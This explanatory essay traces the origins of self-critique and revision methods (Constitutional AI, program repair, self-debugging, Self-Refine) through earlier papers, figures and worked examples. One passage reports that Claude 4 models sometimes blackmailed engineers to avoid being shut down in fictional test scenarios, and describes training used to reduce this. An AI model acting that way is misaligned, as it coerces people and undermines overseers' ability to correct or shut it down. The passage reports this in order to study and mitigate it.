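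*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* kept the critiques, although leaving them out would have saved nearly half the computation. The reasons had more to do with oversight than engineering, since written criticism makes the model's reasoning easier to inspect and may help it find subtler harms.

### The debts that the paper acknowledges

*Constitutional AI* is the clearest case in this history of a self-rewriting method that came out of oversight research. Bai and colleagues define scaling supervision, the first of their four aims, as "techniques that leverage AI to help humans to more efficiently supervise AI", and they call their method an extreme form of it. They say AI supervision can keep up only if the supervisor's abilities grow along with those of the system it supervises and the supervisor keeps to the intended goals. They also warn that automating decisions may make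 them harder to inspect. Their other aims, which are less about oversight, are to make answers less evasive, make the rules more transparent, and speed up experiments by removing the need to collect new labels each time the goal changes.

Bai and colleagues list three earlier studies that used self-critique or natural language feedback, and say that "their methods are very similar to our supervised constitutional step". One is by Saunders and colleagues and another by Scheurer and colleagues. The third, by Jieyu Zhao and co-authors in 2021, tested whether language models understand ethical advice written in plain words, and did not come from oversight research. Bai and colleagues also cite debate and iterated amplification as work on scaling supervision in general.

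Describing work as "very similar" acknowledges a resemblance but doesn't quite name a source. The details are stronger evidence of influence. Constitutional revision follows the same order of steps as the Scheurer study but replaces the person's criticism with the model's own, which Saunders and colleagues had shown could be useful. The main addition is the principles, and even those had a recent precedent in Sparrow, a dialogue system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built around separate rules for different kinds of harm. Bai and colleagues note the resemblance and describe Sparrow's rules as more carefully designed than theirs.

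"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also names chain-of-thought prompting as a source. It cites work on intermediate "scratchpads" and step-by-step reasoning, and its reinforcement learning stage uses the prompt "Let's think step-by-step" from a 2022 study by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues. The paper's discussion counts the critiques as chain-of-thought reasoning too, since the model writes out what is wrong before it writes the new answer. The critique step is closer to the oversight research the paper acknowledges, because chain-of-thought prompting as such involves no finished draft and no rewriting.

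Shared authors also link *Constitutional AI* to oversight research. They include Ethan Perez, from the Scheurer study, and Dario Amodei, from the debate and iterated amplification proposals. Of the 36 authors of the study by Kadavath and colleagues, 34 also appear on *Constitutional AI*, and its reinforcement learning stage relies directly on their finding that models can give well-calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions. A 2022 Anthropic study of scalable oversight, led by Samuel Bowman, shares 41 of its 46 authors with the paper. Overlap between two papers from one company could just mean that the company lists most of its staff on everything, but the contribution statement in *Constitutional AI* is more specific. It credits Jared Kaplan with the main ideas, in discussion with Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath, and names Bowman, Perez and Amodei among the colleagues whose conversations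 shaped the work. The acknowledgements thank Paul Christiano, Amodei's co-author on both proposals, for discussions.

None of the critique paper's seven authors is on the list. Bai and colleagues took an idea from OpenAI and cited it, but they reused none of its material, including the critiques it had released. Their comparison of critiqued and direct revision repeats OpenAI's comparison of conditional and direct refinement, but anyone who wondered whether the critique was necessary would have run the same control.

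### Training the model or rewriting each answer

Constitutional revision is ordinary prompted self-refinement up to the fine-tuning step. A method such as Self-Refine gives the rewritten answer to the user and leaves the model's parameters (its weights) unchanged. Bai and colleagues instead used the rewritten answers to change the weights of a model that then answers in a single pass.

Four rounds of critique and revision take nine model calls per prompt, or about 1.6 million calls for 182,831 prompts before training begins. The trained model then needs only one call per answer, while a loop that runs at answer time makes nine calls for every question. But the loop can respond to the problems in a particular answer, and users can read its critiques. The trained model has only the habits it learned from earlier revisions, including any bad ones.

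*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by running the constitutional loop at answer time. The model sees the full list of principles before it writes, then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each one. It criticises and rewrites the answer only if a rating falls below 3. This saves computation and avoids needless revision of good answers, which was the problem in the later rounds of the grocery example. Bell and colleagues report that the method reduced rare but serious violations in particular, and that it used between a half and a fifth as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as straightforward adaptations of other self-correction methods. They attribute the gain to models being better at spotting violations than at avoiding them. They also fine-tuned a model on the drafts and rewrites collected during use, which returns the method to Anthropic's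 original use of revisions as training data.

The 2022 revisions were themselves training data, and the preference model learned from separate multiple-choice judgements. Bell and colleagues wrongly describe the original critiques and revisions as used only to train a preference model for reinforcement learning.

### Whether developers still use it

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, but in January 2026 it replaced the list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it uses the constitution at various stages of training, that its approach had "evolved significantly" since 2023, and that Claude itself writes training data from the document, including responses in line with its values and rankings of possible responses. The announcement does not mention critiques or revisions. Fortune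 (2026) reported that Claude uses the principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, but the report may simply have repeated the standard description of the 2022 method. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed the constitution's role in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Askell helped design the first experiments in 2022 and now heads Anthropic's work on Claude's personality.

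Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give much better evidence because they describe the actual steps. They wanted to stop Claude 4 models from blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down, which the models sometimes did in fictional test scenarios. They built a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude drafts a reply under instructions that encourage it to follow the constitution. Then a fresh instance of Claude reads the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the reply to fit that section better. The rewritten replies become training data.

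Kutasov and colleagues then removed steps one at a time to see which ones mattered. With the full procedure, the trained model misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios. Without the final review and rewrite, the rate was 19%, not far below Claude Sonnet 4's original 22%, so nearly all the benefit came from that single round. The result is striking, but it comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. It also leaves open the old question of how much the critique contributes, because the researchers removed the review and the rewrite together.

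Another part of the project used explicit critique. Claude wrote documents about the constitution for use in training, and a fresh instance had to list each document's problems and write an improved version in the same reply, or copy the document unchanged if it needed no work. The 2022 team had also allowed for answers that were already good. Kutasov and colleagues applied the project's techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Their co-author Jan Leike had worked on OpenAI's critique paper before he joined Anthropic.

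Academic groups have kept closer to the original method. *Statutory AI* (2026) uses articles of a penal code as its principles, chosen by hand for each category of harmful request, and asks for step-by-step reasoning in both the critique and the revision. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses separate prompts for the critique and the revision, then trains a small model from the French company Mistral on the revised answers. Its revision prompt leaves out the principle and tells the model to work only from the critique, which must list the required changes. The revision therefore depends on the critique, whereas in 2022 the revision instruction already named the faults.

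The recipe also has a poor record on small models. *Constitution or Collapse* (2025) reports rerunning both stages on Llama 3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the method as greatly improving harmlessness while reducing helpfulness somewhat, and cites the Llama experiment as a case of model collapse, in which a model gets worse from training on model-written text. Bai and colleagues had found that critiques helped small models most.

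## Does self-debugging descend from program repair?

The evidence that self-debugging descends from program repair is good, and better than the evidence for any debt to oversight research. Software engineers were correcting faulty programs automatically long before anyone prompted a language model to debug its own code. They could do this because a computer can run code and compare the result with the expected one. It is harder to check whether a rewritten answer is less harmful than its draft, and Bai and colleagues needed crowdworkers or a preference model to judge that.

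### Proposing a patch and testing it

Program repair starts from a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. In the classic approach, called generate and validate, a tool proposes candidate patches, runs the tests on each, and keeps a patch that passes them all.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that a patch is correct. Xia and Zhang (2023), in *Conversational Automated Program Repair*, call a patch that passes every test "plausible" and leave a human developer to decide whether it is correct.

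GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, generated patches by imitating evolution. It deleted, inserted and swapped statements in the faulty program, and the inserted statements came from elsewhere in the same program. It then ran the tests on each variant and bred the next generation from those that did best. Weimer and colleagues repaired ten C programs this way. GenProg concentrated its changes on the statements executed during the failing test and gave lower scores to variants that still failed it. But it made no use of what the program had returned or why that was wrong.

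Later tools filled in templates for common bugs, or treated repair as translation and trained a neural network on pairs of faulty and corrected code. Neural networks could also use error messages, which carry more information than a score.

### Learning to read error messages

A compiler turns source code into something a computer can run. When it fails, it reports an error message and a line number, but the line that needs changing is often a different one. *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (Yasunaga and Liang, 2020) gives an example in which the compiler reports an error on line 9 of a C++ program, where the code gets the size of a variable `a`. The mistake is on line 5, which declares `a` as a single character instead of a string of text.

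Their system, DrRepair, builds a graph that connects the symbols in the compiler's message to the same symbols in the code, so that a neural network can trace `a` from line 9 back to line 5. Training the network required many pairs of broken and working programs, and few existed. Yasunaga and Liang took 310,000 working programs from a contest site and damaged them, for example by deleting a bracket or changing a variable's type, which gave them about 1.5 million extra training examples. On DeepFix, a collection of faulty C programs by students, DrRepair fully repaired 68.2%, compared with 45.3% for the best earlier system.

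They also used DrRepair to repair C++ programs written by another model. It raised the share of programming tasks solved to 48.4%, 3.7 points above the previous best. So by 2020 repair researchers were already correcting machine-written code, though with a separate model trained for the job.

Random errors don't look much like human ones, since a random edit may drop any bracket, while people mostly lose brackets inside other brackets. Yasunaga and Liang (2021) dealt with this in *Break-It-Fix-It* by training two models together, a fixer and a breaker. The fixer tries to correct real faulty code, and a parser, which checks syntax, keeps only the attempts that worked. The breaker learns from these corrections to put realistic mistakes into good code, which gives the fixer more training data. After two rounds on Python code from GitHub, the fixer's accuracy had risen from 62.0% to 90.5%. A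 fix counted as successful if the code parsed after a small edit, so the code could still do the wrong thing.

*CodeRL* (2022), by Hung Le and colleagues, used unit tests to train a model that writes code. A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. CodeRL used the test results as the reward in reinforcement learning, and a second model, trained to predict errors, supplied intermediate rewards. The system also used example tests and the error-predicting model when it generated programs.

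Both *Break-It-Fix-It* and *CodeRL* call the component that judges the code a "critic". In *Break-It-Fix-It* the critic is a compiler or parser that returns 1 for good code and 0 for bad. *CodeRL* uses the word in its usual reinforcement learning sense, for a model that estimates expected reward. Neither critic writes a text that a person could read and check, so the shared term doesn't show a link to oversight research.

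All of these systems are learned refiners, which could use outside feedback only after their developers had collected or generated a large set of training examples.

### Repair as a conversation

By 2022, researchers had found that a large language model could repair code without such training. They gave it the faulty function in a prompt and sampled patches until one passed the tests. Xia and Zhang considered this wasteful because the model often repeated the same wrong patch and the prompt contained nothing about the tests or why earlier patches had failed.

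"Conversational Automated Program Repair" (January 2023) proposed alternating between generating patches and validating them. The model writes one patch and the system runs the tests. If a test fails, the system adds the patch and the failed test to the prompt and has the model write another patch. After a set number of turns, three in most of the paper's experiments, the system starts over.

Their example is a function that lists the prime numbers up to a given limit. It should keep a number only if dividing it by every smaller prime leaves a remainder, but the faulty code checks whether dividing by *any* of them does. The list of primes starts empty, so the check always fails and the list stays empty. With a limit of 2, the function returns an empty list instead of one containing 2.

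- In the first turn, the model reverses the condition. The function now handles 2 correctly, but for a limit of 4 it returns 2 and 4 instead of 2 and 3.
- In the second turn, with that failure in the prompt, the model replaces *any* with *all*, which is the right correction. It also shortens the loop by one step, so another test fails.
- In the third turn, the model restores the full loop, and every test passes.

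Xia and Zhang tested ten models on 30 bugs, each in a Python and a Java version, and compared conversation with repeated sampling from the same prompt. One mid-sized model, CodeGen with 6 billion parameters, correctly fixed 18 of the 30 Java bugs by repeated sampling, with an average of 19.8 tries, and 22 by conversation, with an average of 13.5. Codex, OpenAI's model for code, had less to gain because it already fixed 28 by repeated sampling, and conversation brought it to 29.

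Feedback worked better when it included the failed test. A smaller CodeGen model found plausible patches for 26 of the Python bugs with that information, and for 20 when the feedback was only that its patch was wrong.

ChatGPT had no official API at the time, so Xia and Zhang pasted the prompts in by hand and allowed three tries per bug. ChatGPT fixed 26 of the Java bugs, while Codex fixed 21 under the same limit. Xia and Zhang attributed the difference partly to ChatGPT's size and partly to its training on dialogue.

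This is very nearly self-debugging, and it came from program repair researchers. They cite work on chain-of-thought prompting, and on RLHF to describe how ChatGPT was made, but nothing on critiques for human supervisors. They do discuss a 2021 study by Jacob Austin and colleagues in which people told a model in plain words what was wrong with its code, and the model corrected it. Xia and Zhang present their method as a way to get such feedback without a person.

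### How self-debugging works

Xinyun Chen, Maxwell Lin, Nathanael Schärli and Denny Zhou published *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* three months later. In their method, the model writes a program and explains it, and then either the model or a test run supplies a message about whether the program is correct. The message goes back into the prompt and the model tries again, until the program is judged correct or ten turns have passed. Successful runs mostly ended within three turns.

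Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback:

- The simplest is a bare verdict, a sentence telling the model that the code is right, or that it is wrong and needs fixing.
- Unit-test feedback adds the test that failed and what the program returned, or the error it raised.
- With code explanation, the model also describes its own program line by line in plain language.
- With an execution trace, the model works through what each line would do on a sample input. The model predicts these steps itself, so the trace can be wrong.

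The explanation imitates rubber duck debugging, in which programmers explain their code aloud to a rubber duck. They often find mistakes this way without any outside feedback, because describing each line helps them notice when the code does something different from what they say.

One of the worked examples in their prompts shows the loop on a small bug. The task is to find how many places a string must rotate before it reads the same again. For "abab" the answer is 2, and for "aaaa" it is 1. Without its special cases for very short strings, and with shorter names, the faulty program is:

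```python
def rotations(s):
    best = len(s)
    for i, c in enumerate(s):
        if c == s[0] and i < best:
            best = i
    return best
```

The program looks for the earliest position that holds the same character as the start of the string. That is always position 0, since the first character equals itself, so the program returns 0 for everything. The test expects 1 for "aaaa". The feedback reports the call, the 0 that came back and the 1 that the test wanted, and asks for a fix. The corrected program tries each rotation in turn:

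```python
def rotations(s):
    n = len(s)
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        if s[i:] + s[:i] == s:
            return i
    return n
```

Rotating "aaaa" by one place gives the original string, so the function returns 1. The test passes, and the loop ends after a message that the code is correct.

A second version of this example adds a line-by-line explanation of the faulty code. Its last entry describes the final line as returning the minimum number of rotations, which it should do but doesn't. Someone who read only the explanation would have no reason to suspect a bug, but the test exposes it.

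Another example in the same prompt counts the ways to cover a 3-by-*n* board with dominoes. The faulty function passes the one test the model can see, for a board of width 2, but for width 4 it returns 7 instead of 11. The prompt marks this program as wrong even though it passes. Chen and colleagues used this prompt for a benchmark that hides two of its three tests, and they wanted the model to judge programs that had passed the visible one. Program repair had long faced the same problem, because a plausible patch, one that passes the available tests, can still be incorrect.

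### What each kind of feedback added

Chen and colleagues tested self-debugging on three tasks. In Spider, the model writes a database query to answer a question in English, with no tests. In TransCoder, it translates a C++ function into Python and sees all ten tests. In MBPP, the benchmark with hidden tests, it writes a short Python function from a description. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after debugging with whichever kind of feedback worked best. Choosing the best kind afterwards slightly overstates the gains a user could count on.

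| Task | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 81.3 → 84.1 | 71.1 → 72.2 | 73.2 → 73.6 | 64.7 → 64.9 |
| TransCoder | 80.4 → 92.5 | 89.1 → 92.7 | 77.3 → 90.4 | 70.0 → 76.6 |
| MBPP | 61.4 → 70.8 | 67.6 → 74.2 | 72.8 → 80.6 | 47.2 → 53.2 |

The gains are large where tests exist and mostly tiny where they don't. On Spider only Codex improved by more than about one point.

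Most of Codex's 12.1-point gain on TransCoder came from the bare verdict, which added 8.9 points. The verdict contained no details, but the system had run the tests to decide when to send it. Details of the failed test added another 2.3 points, and the model's explanation of its code added 0.9. The execution trace did worse than the bare verdict, at 87.9% against 89.3%. When Chen and colleagues had the model judge its own code without running the tests, the best gain on this task fell to 3.5 points.

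Most of the benefit therefore came from running tests to separate good code from bad, which program repair had always done. The explanation, the part most like a written critique, helped most on Spider, where it accounted for all of Codex's 2.8-point gain. For instance, it helped the model notice that a query returned countries where people speak English and French when the question asked about official languages.

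### What the paper cites, and for what

The version of October 2023 has a full account of related work, though some of its references may be later additions.

The self-debugging paper's abstract presents the method as a successor to program repair approaches, and its introduction explains that earlier methods needed extra training for a repair model, whereas self-debugging only needs a prompt. A separate passage on code repair cites DrRepair, *Break-It-Fix-It* and CodeRL, among others, and mentions the use of compiler and execution errors. Chen and colleagues also drew on repair research for the execution trace, which they justify by citing earlier repair models that improved when trained on traces. One of the papers they cite for this is *Synthesize, Execute and Debug* (2020), in which a neural network writes a program, runs it and then repairs it. Xinyun Chen co-wrote that paper, so she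 had been working on this cycle for at least three years before she did it with prompts.

Chen and colleagues cite chain-of-thought research as evidence that models can describe their own solutions. They also call their explanation step "relevant in spirit" to chain-of-thought prompting because it has the model write out useful analysis first. They cite a programming handbook from 2000 for rubber duck debugging.

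Oversight research has a smaller role. Chen and colleagues cite the critique paper by Saunders and colleagues once in the text, in a list of studies where model-written critiques improved results on natural language tasks. The same sentence cites *Constitutional AI* for reducing harmful outputs, and they later describe its two training stages. Neither citation concerns supervising AI systems. But Chen and colleagues say that "these observations" inspired the explanation step, and the observations include the success of critiques as well as models' ability to describe their solutions. So oversight research is part of their account of where the idea came from.

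But they depart from the critique paper by asking the model to explain the program instead of saying what is wrong with it. They point out that nobody had yet shown model-written critiques to work for code. In preliminary experiments they also had the model write messages about errors in the program's logic, but these added nothing to the line-by-line explanation.

Chen and colleagues cite *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (March 2023) for the claim that models could not yet correct code without outside feedback. That paper has a closer connection to oversight research. Its authors include Jérémy Scheurer, Jon Ander Campos and Ethan Perez, who also worked on the 2022 study in which a model rewrote summaries from human criticism. The claim gave Chen and colleagues a gap to fill, but the paper can't have given them their method, because it came out only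 weeks before theirs.

Chen and colleagues cite neither debate nor recursive reward modelling. They also omit GenProg and, more surprisingly, Xia and Zhang's conversational repair, the method most like self-debugging. The two groups may have arrived at the same loop separately, but both cite the 2021 study in which people corrected a model's code in conversation. Chen and colleagues thank its first author, Jacob Austin, for discussions. None of the people they thank worked on the critique paper.

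### Repairing a program or writing a new one

Chen and colleagues argued that debugging reduces the number of samples needed. On Spider, generating one program and debugging it did as well as choosing among 16 programs without debugging. This comparison includes only the initial programs, not the explanations and rewrites, which also require computation.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made the comparison at equal cost. Their procedure starts with $n_p$ independent programs. If every one fails its tests, the model writes $n_{fr}$ pairs of feedback and repaired program for each. The total number of programs is

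$$k = n_p + n_p\, n_{fr}$$

and the baseline is $k$ fresh programs from the same model, checked against the same tests. Ten programs with one repair each make 20, so the fair competitor is best-of-20. Tests help the baseline as well, because they identify a correct program as soon as the model happens to write one.

After a program has failed, a repair succeeds with probability $r$ and a fresh attempt with probability $p$, so repair is worthwhile only if $r > p$. Both tend to be high on easy problems and low on hard ones, which makes it difficult to predict which will be larger. A repair also requires the model to write an explanation, which takes computation that $k$ doesn't count. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis counting all the text generated, and the trends were much the same.

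The experiments used two sets of Python problems, the easier HumanEval and APPS, which ranges from introductory exercises to contest problems. On APPS, GPT-4 solved up to 8% more problems with repair than the baseline did, while GPT-3.5 improved only marginally. On HumanEval, the open model Code Llama improved by up to 10% and GPT-3.5 by up to 3%. These are relative gains at the most favourable settings.

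The benefit of repair depended on how many programs GPT-4 started with. On APPS, ten initial programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh ones. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger first batch is more likely to include a program close enough to the right answer for a repair to work.

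### Where the feedback falls short

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the explanation was the weakest step in the repair, so they had stronger models write it while Code Llama still rewrote the code. Code Llama repaired 9.1% of its failed HumanEval programs with its own feedback, 20.1% with feedback from GPT-3.5 and 39.3% with feedback from GPT-4.

Sixteen participants, fifteen of them graduate students, explained what was wrong with 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests. Two participants worked on each program. For each program, GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each participant's explanation and 25 from each of two explanations of its own.

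| Difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's feedback | Repairs that passed, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Overall | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The human explanations were better mainly because they were more often accurate. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. The participants said they were unsure in 7 cases, and GPT-4 never did.

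One of GPT-4's mistakes involved a program that counts votes and announces a winner. The program required the winner to have more than half of all votes, although the task required only more votes than any other candidate. GPT-4 proposed changing "more than half" to "at least half", which does not fix the error.

The study was small, and most of its problems were easy. The participants also had help, since each saw the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, and they could run the code. Olausson and colleagues did not record how long the participants took. Even so, the gap is so large that it is hard to attribute most of GPT-4's failures to the rewriting step.

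Scheurer and colleagues had used this arrangement, in which a person criticises and a model rewrites, for summaries in 2022. The weakness Olausson and colleagues found also resembles the gap Saunders and colleagues had measured between noticing a flaw and explaining it. In self-debugging a test detects the flaw, so the model only has to explain it, and GPT-4 often could not. Olausson and colleagues cite neither paper. They place self-repair in the history of code repair, with Gupta and colleagues' 2020 system, CodeRL and the work of Yasunaga and Liang as precedents, and regard feedback in words as the main novelty.

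### The loop in coding agents

Benchmarks that come with tests are a favourable setting for self-debugging. Olausson and colleagues point out that in real software projects, descriptions are often incomplete, code depends on other code far away, and many pieces have no tests. Coding agents take on this setting by letting the model control the debugging loop. SWE-agent (2024), for example, lets a model search a project's files, edit them and run commands, including the tests. The model decides when to run a test and how to respond to a failure, and it can write a new test to reproduce a bug that the existing ones miss.

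Researchers who build such systems still cite conversational repair. *FailureMem* (2026), a framework for autonomous software repair, cites it alongside SWE-agent, and *CausalRepair* (2026) cites it too. Both refer to the later version of Xia and Zhang's work, whose title includes the result that it fixed 162 of 337 bugs for 42 cents each. The wording echoes the title of a 2012 paper on GenProg, which fixed 55 of 105 bugs for eight dollars each.

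## Does Self-Refine descend from post-editing and learned text editors?

Researchers who wanted machines to improve ordinary prose, such as a hotel review or a reply in a conversation, needed a way to find its faults without the tests used for programs. They had worked on this problem for almost thirty years before Self-Refine appeared in March 2023. Self-Refine descends from learned text editors. Its authors had built several of them, and they name one as probably the closest work to theirs. The evidence for a debt to post-editing is much weaker, consisting of a resemblance and one indirect link.

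### Correcting a finished translation

Japanese has no equivalent of "a" and "the", so programs that translated Japanese into English in the early 1990s often chose the wrong article. In *Automated Postediting of Documents*, Kevin Knight and Ishwar Chander (1994) corrected the output without changing the translation program. Their editor chose an article for each noun phrase using more than 200,000 rules that a learning program had derived from English text. They argued that a separate editor, unlike a fix inside one system, could work with any translation system.

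In *Statistical Phrase-Based Post-Editing* (2007), Michel Simard, Cyril Goutte and Pierre Isabelle treated a commercial translation system's output as if it were a foreign language. They trained a second system to translate that output into corrected text, using raw translations paired with versions that human editors had corrected. The second system's output was better than both the commercial system's and that of a statistical system translating directly from the original.

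Both editors worked in one pass, but *Iterative Refinement for Machine Translation* (Roman Novak, Michael Auli and David Grangier, 2016) describes one that could make several. Translation systems usually write from left to right and can't change an early word after seeing a later one. This editor was a neural network trained to read the source sentence and the current translation, then replace single words. It made less than one change per sentence on average and raised BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations, by at most 0.4 points.

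*Deliberation Networks for Sequence Generation*, by Yingce Xia and colleagues (2017), combined drafting and polishing in one system with two decoders, the parts of a neural network that write the output. The first decoder writes a rough translation. The second uses the whole draft to write the final one, so its choice of opening words can take into account how the sentence will probably end.

With $R_\phi$ for an editor that has its own trained parameters $\phi$, the refinement step in this tradition is

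$$y_{t+1} = R_\phi(x,\, y_t).$$

Simard's editor took only the draft $y_t$ as input, and the later editors also took the source $x$. None of the four systems generated feedback. What an editor had learned about faults in drafts stayed in its parameters and showed only in the correction.

The second version of *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, May 2023) cites none of these four papers. It does cite *Learning to Model Editing Processes* (2022), in which Machel Reid and Graham Neubig trained models on sequences of edits and presented the work as an extension of single-step editing models for translation and other tasks. Neubig is a translation researcher who had recently written two papers with Aman Madaan, the first author of Self-Refine, one about solving maths problems by writing programs and the other about making programs faster. The idea of repeated editing could therefore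 have passed from translation to Self-Refine through Neubig's work, but these connections don't prove that it did, and nothing in the method is specific to translation.

### Editors that learned from revisions and scores

The three editing systems that matter most to Self-Refine all date from the second half of 2022. Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta built PEER (plan, edit, explain, repeat). They trained it on Wikipedia's edit history, which contains every version of each article and, usually, a short comment from the editor on each change. Given a text and a plan such as "add more detail about the early years", PEER makes the edit and explains it, and the user can then ask for another.

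Most kinds of writing have no public record of edits, so for those the researchers trained a companion model to guess an earlier draft from a finished text. *Break-It-Fix-It* had used much the same method for code a year earlier, when it trained a breaker to put realistic mistakes into good programs.

Re3, by Kevin Yang and colleagues, generates stories of more than two thousand words. A prompted GPT-3 drafts a plan and then several candidate continuations for each passage. Trained scoring models pick the candidate that best fits the plot and the preceding text. Finally, Re3 checks for contradictions, such as a change in a character's age, and prompts GPT-3 to correct them. In a comparison table, Madaan and colleagues describe Re3 as roughly Self-Refine, but limited to one domain and with trained critics.

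They reserve the word "closest" for *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022), by Sean Welleck and colleagues. Here one model, the generator, writes an answer and a second, the corrector, learns to improve it. The corrector needs examples of worse and better answers to the same question, and the training procedure manufactures them:

1. The generator writes many answers to each question.
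2. A value function $v$ scores every answer. For a maths problem it can simply check the final number.
3. The procedure pairs up answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same question where $v(y') > v(y)$. It favours pairs with a large improvement and similar wording, so that the corrector learns to edit a text instead of replacing it.
4. The corrector trains on these pairs, then corrects some answers itself. Its corrections join the pool, and the process repeats.

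Suppose the generator writes two programs for a word problem, one that adds a discount and one that correctly subtracts it. The first scores 0 and the second scores 1, and from this pair the corrector learns to change the plus to a minus. The corrector can be far smaller than the generator, so it can improve a very large model's output without that model being trained.

Self-Refine removes the training from this design and uses the generator as the corrector. Welleck is also one of Self-Refine's sixteen authors. The paper borrows a test from his earlier work, in which the system tries to correct only answers known to be wrong.

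The Self-Refine paper lists three advantages over Welleck's trained corrector. Welleck's method writes no explicit feedback, needs a new corrector for each task, and scored lower on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems with 1,319 test questions. With GPT-3 as the generator, it solved 45.9% of the problems and Self-Refine solved 55.7%. That 9.8-point margin overstates the gain from rewriting. Self-Refine started from prompts that ask for a solution in Python, borrowed from the maths paper with Neubig, and GPT-3 solved 52.0% with those prompts alone, according to the same appendix. If both results used the same version of GPT-3, the first draft accounts for 6.1 points of the margin and rewriting for at most 3.7.

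### From a user's complaint to the model's own

Four of Self-Refine's authors, Niket Tandon, Aman Madaan, Peter Clark and Yiming Yang, had spent the previous years on the related problem of improving a deployed model from its users' complaints without retraining it.

In December 2021, with Keisuke Sakaguchi, they released *Interscript*, a dataset of 8,466 examples about everyday procedures. Each example contains a model-generated script (such as the steps for baking a cake), a user's comment on what is wrong with it, and the corrected script. These are the inputs and output of conditional refinement. The dataset came out six months before the critique paper by Saunders and colleagues.

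*Learning to Repair* (2022) added a memory that stores users' comments on errors. When a similar request comes in, the system retrieves the comment, and a trained corrector turns its general advice into specific edits. *Memory-Assisted Prompt Editing to Improve GPT-3 After Deployment* (2022), by the same four researchers, has no corrector. In one example, GPT-3 interpreted "What word is similar to good?" as a request for a word that sounds like "good", but the user wanted a synonym. The system stores the user's clarification and adds it to the prompt for similar questions, without changing GPT-3 itself.

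By early 2022, this group had feedback in plain words, rewriting guided by that feedback, and a method that worked by prompting alone, and had needed no oversight research for any of them. They lacked only a model that could write the feedback in place of the user, which Saunders and colleagues and then Bai and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated during 2022.

Madaan and colleagues say the way people revise their own work inspired this last step. Their introduction cites psychological studies of problem solving and composition from 1962, 1981 and 1983, and gives the example of someone who drafts an email reading "Send me the data ASAP", notices that it sounds rude, and softens it. This inspiration is plausible, but nobody can check it, as with those that other authors name. It also fits the group's earlier work, in which a person noticed what needed fixing.

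### One model, three prompts

Self-Refine uses few-shot prompts for drafting, feedback and rewriting. The examples in the drafting prompt contain inputs and outputs. The feedback prompt's examples add comments on the outputs, and the rewriting prompt's examples also include the improved outputs.

The comments in the demonstrations have to be specific, pointing to a particular part of the text or program, and actionable, proposing a change that would probably help. For example, "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop" meets both requirements, unlike "Improve the efficiency of the code."

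The rewriting step also differs from the basic loop because the prompt keeps every earlier draft and comment:

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{ref}},\, x,\, y_0,\, fb_0,\, y_1,\, fb_1,\, \ldots,\, y_t,\, fb_t)$$

Self-Refine keeps earlier drafts and comments in the prompt so that the model does not repeat its mistakes. This makes each call longer than the last, and by the fourth rewrite the prompt contains four drafts and four sets of comments.

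The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. To criticise an acronym, the model follows a rubric, rating it out of 5 for ease of pronunciation, ease of spelling, relation to the title, pleasant associations and familiarity, giving a reason for each rating and adding up the total. In one demonstration, for an underwater breathing product with no accessories, "UBPA" gets 19 out of 25 and "SCUBA" gets 23.

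A rewrite can improve a draft in one respect and worsen it in another. One series of acronyms went from USTACCSF (11 points) to TACC-SIM (17), then TACCSF (12), then TACC-SIMF (17). When generating acronyms, Self-Refine therefore returns the draft with the highest score, which isn't always the last. Saunders and colleagues' system could similarly keep the original summary when the model's flaw score did not favour the rewrite. That score was learned from human labels, whereas Self-Refine's comes from the same prompted model that wrote the acronym.

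Some of the demonstrations are careless. In the one for rewriting acronyms, the improved version, "CSCLE", is described as not well known but scores 5 out of 5 for familiarity. Its ratings add up to 24, but the total is given as 23. In another, the task is to write a sentence that includes the words "animal", "catch", "horse", "lasso" and "ride". The final feedback lists no missing words, although "animal" never appears. The models still improved their output, so perhaps they learned the format of the exercise from these demonstrations more than the standard of criticism.

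### What the loop gained

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table gives the scores first without the loop and then with it.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making a program faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
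| Making a program more readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Solving maths problems | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
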